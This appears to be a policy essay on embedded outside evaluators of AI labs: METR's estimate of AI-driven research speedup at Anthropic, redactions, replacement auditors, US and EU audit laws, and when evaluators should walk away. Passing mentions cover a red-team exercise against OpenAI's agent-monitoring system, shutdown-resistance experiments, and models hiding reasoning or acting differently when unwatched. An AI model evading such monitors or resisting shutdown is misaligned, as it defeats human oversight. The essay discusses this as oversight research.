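METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

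### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already published its own answer in its August risk report. Benzinga (2026) reported that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but that Anthropic didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic also said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains.

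METR had the private version of the report, which Brinsa compares with the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR worked out from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

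It would be easy to read METR's own estimate of about two as proof that Anthropic's statement was false, but the figures measure different things. Anthropic was comparing its speed with AI to its speed without AI. METR was comparing Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace in an earlier period. Because METR also guessed how much of the increase came from AI, its figures allow a rough conversion. Let *R* be the current pace as a multiple of the old one, and *s* the share of the increase that AI caused. Without AI's contribution to the increase, the pace would be *R* − *s*(*R* − 1), so the speedup from AI is:

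*R* / (*R* − *s*(*R* − 1))

With *s* at 0.8, this gives:

| Current pace compared with the old one | Implied speedup from AI |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 times |

METR's central estimates therefore put the speedup from AI somewhat below a factor of two, as Anthropic had. The true multiplier is probably higher than the formula gives, because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period, and progress on benchmarks isn't the same as the speed of research. Even so, the August statement was defensible. But someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" couldn't have known that Anthropic put its speedup at almost two and thought it might be higher.

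In its other document of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is meant to alert people before the danger arrives. The two views are compatible, since an early warning comes while the risk is still low. So a company shouldn't wait until it is sure it has crossed the threshold, because by then the warning may no longer be early.

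In its May review, METR found Anthropic's evidence on the same kind of risk inadequate but accepted the conclusion. In November, after seeing the private report and a lot of internal data, it doubted a conclusion as well. METR's short evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September had given Anthropic a result it could cite to support its own view, but deeper access produced a finding that would be harder for a company to use as an endorsement.

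It also took a long time to reach the public. Anthropic's August wording stood for about twelve weeks before METR's comment on it appeared. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 during that period, when METR staff had been studying the company's internal data for almost six weeks. Brinsa worries that if models help to build their successors, oversight will have to happen in the gap between an advance inside a lab and its disclosure. A careful assessment that takes eleven weeks may be out of date by the time it is published.

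### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed this at the top of the assessment, under an agreement that let it report whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had some difficulty describing certain redactions without revealing what they covered.

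This can be read as evidence in favour of embedding. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, yet it let METR publish a comparison that made the company's public wording look evasive, quote from the private report, and state that the company may have missed its own warning line. METR was also free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. If Anthropic had wanted METR only as cover, it would have removed the 1.97 figure, which it could easily have justified as confidential.

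METR also disclosed problems in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR reported this although it had reached no conclusion on the question. It also said that the team member who had been discussing a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies.

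On the other reading, the public learned what METR thinks but not why. By METR's own account, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. Outside experts would be especially useful here because they might weigh the evidence differently, but they can't see it. They can examine the benchmark trend, but the guess that AI caused 80% of the speedup depends on information that only METR and Anthropic have. METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

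The redactions also left the public with less than Anthropic had led people to expect. In its October announcement, Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators would see the information and "share evidence and reasoned conclusions". Three weeks later the public had the conclusions and less than half of the best evidence. Stricter rules might not have changed much. Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, so the categories in the October terms may well cover the redacted material. The signatories of the Forum's letter would also allow redactions to protect intellectual property.

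Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a serious argument, including for people who want a pause, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would help any lab that wanted to go faster. It also suits Anthropic commercially, and readers can't tell which details would have helped a rival and which would only have been inconvenient for Anthropic.

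METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic lost little or nothing to redaction, but they drew on much less sensitive material. An evaluator with more access to a company tends to learn things the company has better reasons to hide, so the public may see a smaller share of the evidence. METR probably understands Anthropic much better than it did in May, and the public's understanding has improved less.

Three changes would narrow the gap without giving secrets to competitors. A second evaluator could study the same unredacted evidence and publish its own estimate, as the signatories intended when they asked for several organisations that are free to disagree. Redactions could expire, which the signatories also proposed. If research is moving twice as fast as before, last year's methods should lose their commercial value sooner. METR could also show the full evidence to Anthropic's board or to a government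 body such as the UK institute, and either could ask difficult questions in private.

Press coverage mostly repeated the headline figure. AP (2026) summed up the analysis as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and described METR as an independent monitoring group. That summary left out the range, the redactions and the restriction to well-specified tasks. The figure may attract investors, as METR's time-horizon graph seems to have done, but it hardly makes Anthropic look safer than it is.

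### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors in November, two months after Altman backed embedding evaluators. One is Goodfire, in which OpenAI's rival Anthropic had invested. Bringing in several groups fits the Forum's second condition, especially if they have different skills. But if each group examines only one part of a company's work, nobody may be watching how the company makes decisions. The role Amodei described includes checking whether a company follows its own safety practices, and evaluators can do that only if they stay long enough to see what staff do when a deadline approaches.

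In an earlier exercise, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI trying to get past the system that monitors its internal AI agents, much as a METR researcher had done at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, the two groups found vulnerabilities in the system as it had existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR hasn't verified this. An evaluator still inside the company could check the patches by trying the attacks again.

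METR now says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Most of that work has been limited projects, so almost all the evidence on what a permanent team can do comes from Anthropic.

### Access without authority

The November documents are narrower in scope than Amodei's pledge. He wanted embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their commitments, report incidents and look at how training affects alignment, whereas METR studied how fast Anthropic was going. Comparing the private and public risk reports was a useful check on the company's honesty, but Anthropic dropped the planned check on safety spending, which was closer to the role he described.

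A small team with good access established something important about one question in eleven weeks, though Gyges doubted in September that a group as small as METR could even record what Anthropic was doing. The team might do the same for several questions a year if it chose them itself and the company couldn't withdraw one halfway through.

Evaluators' lack of staff is easier to fix than their lack of authority. METR can write that Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold, but Anthropic decides whether it has. Gyges argues that societies usually let an industry regulate itself only where government rules would threaten free speech, as with age ratings for films and video games, and that none of those industries regularly claims to endanger human survival. This is a good reason not to treat embedding evaluators as a substitute for law, but a weaker reason to object to embedding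 them while there is no law, unless lawmakers hold back because they think the evaluators are already handling the problem.

The signatories of the Forum's letter also called embedding a complement to broader outside oversight, not a replacement for it, and wanted their conditions codified and enforced. In its September announcement of the Accenture deal, Anthropic said that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify but don't reduce it.

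Anthropic also acknowledged there that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, raised a similar concern at a conference on the day the METR team's access became public. EconoTimes reports that she called for reviewers with expertise suited to the systems they assess and said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She also warned that testing a model by itself may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Hugging Face was then discussing evaluation work with Anthropic, so she had some stake in the rules, but her point about comparison is right.

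A common measure is especially important for Amodei's plan to slow down. Suppose METR estimates a speedup of 2 at Anthropic and another assessor, using different methods, estimates 1.5 at OpenAI. Nobody could tell which company was moving faster, because METR's own figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Companies that had promised to keep to a common pace could each cite the evaluator whose method suited them. Before embedded evaluators can verify such a promise, they need to agree on a measure, and the labs need to give all of them the same data.

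Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The proposal would partly answer Gyges if it gave evaluators rights that a company couldn't withdraw, such as a fixed term inside the lab, a say in what they investigate, and someone outside the company to settle disputes over redactions.

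## What would happen if outsiders refused to take part?

Outside evaluators could turn down the places that Amodei and other lab leaders have offered them. Alfour would approve, but whether refusing made anyone safer would depend on what happened next. Defenders of evaluation expect that the labs would release the same models with no outsiders checking them. Critics expect that the people and money now devoted to tests would go toward passing laws, raising public alarm or halting frontier training. The labs might also hire other evaluators.

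### Labs without specialist evaluators

The labs have already been through a similar period. For more than a year before August 2024, outside evaluators had little or no access to models before release, as AI Lab Watch complained at the time. The labs kept releasing models, and the lack of outside testing doesn't seem to have delayed them.

The same months offer critics some support, since a lack of outside testing may have left room for a tougher law. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some harms, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he objected to applying strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the system was in use in a high-risk setting. He did not argue that outsiders were already dealing with the risks. The period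 is also weak evidence of what would happen if outsiders refused to take part, because many people then wrongly believed that METR had a standing role at the labs and may have felt reassured by tests that were not taking place.

Outside testing has since become normal at OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two companies on METR's list of partnerships up to September 2026. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of eight companies listed Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max among the leading models. METR had no partnership on any of these. Other outsiders may have tested some of them, but the companies could release them without METR.

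If outsiders refused to take part, labs would also avoid the work and risks of outside testing. AI Lab Watch reported Anthropic saying that working with METR had taken "significant science and engineering support". Early access also raises the risk that someone leaks a release date or a demonstration of the model misbehaving.

Outsiders who refused early access could still test a model after its release, as any customer can. Palisade's shutdown experiments, which Alfour prefers to the evaluators' work, didn't depend on a partnership with a lab, so some alarming results would still come out. But the public would lose what only a lab can provide, such as answers to METR's questions about training, agents' private reasoning, and outside access to models that a company keeps for its own use. Labs might still disclose incidents themselves, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it reported six new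 ones, but outsiders would have much less chance to notice what a lab had missed.

### Who would take the evaluators' place?

Other candidates are already competing for the outside evaluators' job. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the top companies. Alternatives under discussion included startups and businesses that already evaluate AI for clients, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack.

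Accounting and consulting firms seem the most likely replacements. Accenture already has an agreement with Anthropic. In Zeff (2026), *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, a supporter of the Illinois law says people broadly expect labs to use Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC for the audits it requires, though labs could also choose METR, Transluce or AVERI.

If accounting firms took over the work, they would probably do some of it well. An accountant knows how to check whether a company follows its written procedures and whether its records match what managers say. It is harder to imagine an accountant asking whether training had taught a model to hide its reasoning, as METR did in 2025. The firms could hire specialists, but they would be hiring from the small group of people whose organisations had just refused, so the boycott would work only if those people joined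 it too.

Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations leave out how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its answers vary. These are sensible complaints, but mostly those of a business deciding whether to buy a product. A customer has less reason to pay for research on whether the model would behave differently if it detected that it was not being monitored.

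The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues for trusting the accounting model because an auditor stakes its reputation on every signature. Its author, whose group advised on some of the audit bills, points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. That collapse may well have frightened other auditors, but it came after investors had relied on the signature. A penalty that arrives afterwards is much less useful if one bad approval of an AI model can lead to a catastrophe.

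Rival labs would have the skill to review each other and a motive to look hard for faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Curi reports that some people think the competition is too fierce for this to work. If two labs did agree to it, each would know that a harsh report might prompt a harsh one in return.

Critics might welcome a weak replacement for METR, such as a consulting firm, because its approval should reassure people less. But that depends on the audience, and a White House official who distrusts METR might find Booz Allen more convincing. In that case, a boycott would weaken the tests while giving the labs more protection from criticism.

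### What the law requires

Labs would feel a boycott more if the law obliged them to use outsiders. In most places it doesn't.

| Law | Must a lab use outside evaluators? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | In force |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign, with two exceptions | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | No, but it must disclose how far they were involved | In force |
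| New York RAISE Act | No, but it must disclose how far they were involved | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for a yearly compliance audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, they set rules for auditors | Signed in September 2026 |

The first draft of the EU AI Office's code proposed external tests, but The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for such audits. The final code, published in July 2025, does ask for them, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. Enforcement is due in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice*.

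The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a company that signs it to have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for large-scale risks. The company must give them adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators count as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and the company does not control how they reach their conclusions.

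One exception covers a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, if the company has already found the earlier model's risks acceptable or that model was on the market before the code appeared. The new model can score higher on relevant benchmarks only if the gains are small and don't materially raise the risk. A lab's new flagship usually won't meet that condition, so the exception mostly helps smaller models.

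The other exception applies when a company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. If every qualified group refused to work with the labs to force stronger rules, a signatory could show that it had asked them all, release its model without outside evaluation, and still comply with the code. The boycott would therefore suspend the outside evaluation requirement, one of the few rules that already exist.

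In Illinois, by contrast, a developer with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and explains each failure. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send the report to state officials. If it doesn't have the audit done, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Levi and colleagues mention no exemption for a company that can't find an auditor.

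The audit checks only whether a company follows its own published safety framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). It does not assess what the model can do or whether the safeguards are good enough. If the framework says only that the company "may" ask outside experts for input, auditors have no commitment to check.

California and New York both dropped audit requirements from their final AI safety laws, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made outside audits compulsory after four years, and New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, required large developers to hire third-party auditors. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that a New York lab need only summarise its risk assessment and state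 how far outside evaluators took part. A lab could therefore lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part.

The two bills that Newsom signed in September 2026 prepare for stronger outside oversight. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. In December, Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* on a proposed Assure Act that would put outside auditors inside the companies and extend the state's rules to cover model development.

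### Have evaluators helped or hindered these laws?

Evaluators contributed to the central idea of several of these laws, that a company should publish a safety framework and then follow it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch such policies, says one aim was to push companies to prepare safeguards in time, since missing their own standard would embarrass them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and notes that these frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's.

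Evaluators have also helped companies apply the rules. METR (2025) released a template framework that anyone may copy. Its headings match the EU code and include one on independent external evaluators.

The fight over Illinois's bill is better evidence that outside evaluators are useful to lawmakers. The trade group NetChoice opposed the audit requirement, which *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026) called "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". Other trade groups also opposed it, arguing that there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The four-year delay in the early version of SB 53 was similarly meant to let a young auditing industry grow. The trade groups' argument weakens as the number of competent evaluators grows. If METR, Apollo and the rest had refused to work with labs since 2023,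 NetChoice would have had a much better case.

Critics can answer that these are the wrong laws, because they make labs keep promises that the labs wrote themselves and leave them free to decide what to build. Alfour quotes METR's description of responsible scaling policies as a first step labs could take themselves "rather than designed for policymakers". Lawmakers then built on those policies anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, and OpenAI also supported SB 813 and AB 1405. This may mean that these laws don't burden the leading labs much.

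Evaluators plausibly steered legislators towards mild rules, but there's little sign that they displaced strong ones. New York lost an audit clause that would have benefited evaluators, after months of negotiation in which, according to the NYU centre, industry had a heavy influence. In Washington, the obstacle seems to be the White House, which wants the industry to police itself. One official told Curi that companies worried about their models had "every right, reason and ability to throttle" them, because the companies have the expertise. The official's colleagues have complained about METR's ties to the labs, so the administration probably doesn't feel reassured by METR.

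*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats evaluation as support for a process in which companies disclose their practices, the government verifies their claims, and the evidence informs later laws. The report concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation ecosystem. An employee of Transluce was in the writing group, so evaluators are partly recommending their own work. But the government can't verify much without people who know how to check the companies' claims.

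### Did evaluation draw people away from campaigning?

The LessWrong critic who declared if-then commitments dead was commenting on the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The critic said the bet on such commitments had affected where AI safety talent went more than any other decision, and guessed that about 60% of the field's people and money had moved to such plans. That guess includes people working on commitments inside labs and governments as well as those who joined METR or Apollo. Others in the discussion thought it was too high, because many researchers were working on ways to reduce misalignment. The defender added that testing had begun before the commitments and had other uses.

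Barnes replied that METR hadn't used up much experienced technical talent, and that only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another participant then named fourteen METR staff, including Barnes, who had been involved in AI safety for years and would probably have been doing related work otherwise. Barnes accepted a few of the names but discounted others because they had never held a full-time safety post or had worked in grantmaking, policy or management. She agreed that her first wording was too strong. But she could name about 30 experienced safety researchers at Anthropic from memory, and a third participant agreed that Anthropic had taken far more of the field's talent than METR had.

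Barnes is probably right about technical researchers, but the critic was more worried about losing people who can organise, write and persuade. Some of the people Barnes set aside as non-technical are the sort a campaign would want. Nobody in the exchange counted how many of them would have become campaigners. It can't be many at an organisation of about 35 people, although five more people might transform a campaign group.

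Alfour gives a reason to doubt that most would have switched to public campaigning. He says evaluation is an ideal place for employees and funders who care about extinction but don't want to say so in public. If he is right, closing METR might lead some of them to speak up because they felt they had run out of comfortable options, but others would take jobs at labs.

If METR and Apollo had not received their funding, where the money would have gone probably depends on the donor. One commenter under Alfour's essay saw an "unassailable case" that it would have done more good at Palisade or somewhere similar. A donor who already funds several kinds of safety work might well have given it to such a group. The Pew Charitable Trusts, which also supports METR, seems less likely to have paid for a campaign to ban superintelligence.

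It is also unclear what the campaigners would have won. The critic wasn't asking for a sudden pause in 2023, and thought the ideal time to halt was when AI reached roughly the level of capability expected in early 2027. The critic's better goals included liability, limits on data centres, taxes on AI chips and extensive auditing requirements, which would need auditors to carry them out. The British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement have not yet passed a law that acts on it.

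### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether to test a lab's next model. The expected benefit of joining is *f* × *a* × *H*, where *f* is the chance that the evaluator finds a serious problem the lab has missed, *a* is the chance that the lab then acts, and *H* is the harm avoided. The expected harm is *s* × *L*, where *s* is the chance that the evaluator's apparent approval leads to a risky release that someone would otherwise have stopped, and *L* is the harm that release does.

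Suppose *f* is 0.10, *a* is 0.3, *s* is 0.02, and both harms are 100. The expected benefit of joining is 0.10 × 0.3 × 100 = 3 and the expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2, for a net benefit of 1. If the lab acts on only one finding in ten, *a* falls to 0.1, the benefit falls to 1, and joining does net harm.

Now suppose a laxer tester would take the job and provide the same cover. The risky release would happen either way, so the evaluator's choice no longer affects the harm from it. Finally, suppose the evaluator's staff would otherwise do 1.5 units of good as campaigners, equivalent to cutting the chance of a 100-unit harm by 1.5 percentage points.

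| Assumptions | Benefit | Cost of the badge | Net | Net after subtracting 1.5 for talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab acts 30% of the time, no replacement | 3 | 2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Lab acts 10% of the time, no replacement | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Lab acts 30% of the time, laxer replacement | 3 | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Lab acts 10% of the time, laxer replacement | 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |

With no replacement, joining is worthwhile if *a* is above 0.2, or above 0.35 once the loss of talent is counted. With a laxer replacement, any positive *a* is enough, or *a* above 0.15 with that loss counted. So people who agree about how good the tests are can still disagree about whether to run them, because they expect different things from the lab, the replacement or the campaign.

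The replacement rows slightly overstate what evaluators add, since they assume that the laxer tester finds nothing. If that tester had a 4% chance of finding the problem, the evaluator would add only the remaining 6 percentage points, and the +3 would fall to +1.8.

The record supports a high *a* for easy fixes, such as Anthropic's changes to its monitoring, but there is much less evidence that an outside finding has changed a release. A single value of *a* hides the problem that the lab is most likely to act where *H* is small. Multiplying the 30% by a catastrophic harm of 100 may therefore considerably overstate the evaluators' value.

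The value of *s* may be too favorable to the critics, since hardly anyone outside the labs can now stop a release. A law that let a regulator block releases would increase both the possible harm and the possible benefit of evaluation. It would raise *s*, because a clean test might persuade the regulator to allow the release, and it would raise *a*, because the lab would have to act on a bad test.

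Pause advocates who believe a few more campaigners could win a treaty will think 1.5 is much too low. Someone who expects METR's engineers to move to other technical jobs would put the number near zero. The LessWrong exchange about talent was partly an argument about this number, though neither side tried to estimate it.

### When to walk away

An outside evaluator can take part on conditions and leave if the lab breaks them. The most important condition is probably the right to publish. An evaluator's involvement makes a lab look more trustworthy, but if the evaluator can report problems, the public also gets useful information, even when the lab does nothing about them. When Anthropic dropped the planned check on its safety spending, METR stayed and told readers about it, which seems better than leaving. If Anthropic had been able to remove that disclosure, METR's name would have reassured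 people about a check that never took place.

An evaluator would also have good reason to leave if a lab misdescribed the evaluator's work and wouldn't correct it, released a model without answering a serious finding, or gave so little time or access that the test couldn't have found the problem it was meant to look for. If the evaluator published these conditions in advance, the lab would know what to expect, and readers could take the evaluator's staying as some evidence that the lab hadn't done these things.

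Leaving quietly is the worst option if a laxer tester is available, because the lab can still claim outside testing and the public doesn't hear why the better tester left. But confidentiality rules like METR's may leave an evaluator no other choice, because the best reasons for leaving will usually be confidential. An evaluator would need a contract clause, agreed before the work starts, that lets it announce its departure and say which condition the lab broke.

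Labs will take a threat to leave seriously only if leaving would hurt them more than it hurts the evaluator. For now, it would usually hurt the evaluator more. Alfour says insiders have told him that they can't criticise AI companies in public without losing access to the models. METR is in the best position to resist, since it takes no fees and has enough money to keep testing released models. But its purpose is to find out how dangerous the newest systems are, and it can't do that for long from outside. Apollo would lose income as well as access. Accenture, which is both Anthropic's partner and its customer, has the most to lose, so its threat to leave would be the weakest.

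Amodei has said publicly that embedded evaluators will verify Anthropic's conduct, so a public walkout by METR would damage that claim more than any blog post could. The damage would be smaller if Anthropic could quickly announce a respectable replacement. Evaluators could prevent that by agreeing on minimum terms and refusing to replace any evaluator that leaves because a lab broke those terms. The AI Evaluator Forum is the obvious place to try this because it has already published its conditions for embedding, although a joint refusal by organisations that compete for work might raise questions under competition law. The big accounting firms would have to join too, or the labs would hire them instead.

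Illinois will give auditors some leverage from 2028, because labs there will need an auditor every year. The state asks for auditors with demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models, and the fewer people qualify, the harder it will be for a lab to replace one who refuses. California's registry could also strengthen auditors' leverage, or weaken it if most of the people on it are generalists.

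Legislators could also make it harder for a lab to hide an auditor's departure. When the auditor of an American listed company resigns, the company must report the resignation to the securities regulator and disclose any disagreements that preceded it. A similar rule for AI auditors would let them leave without breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a lab that kept losing its auditors would have to explain why.
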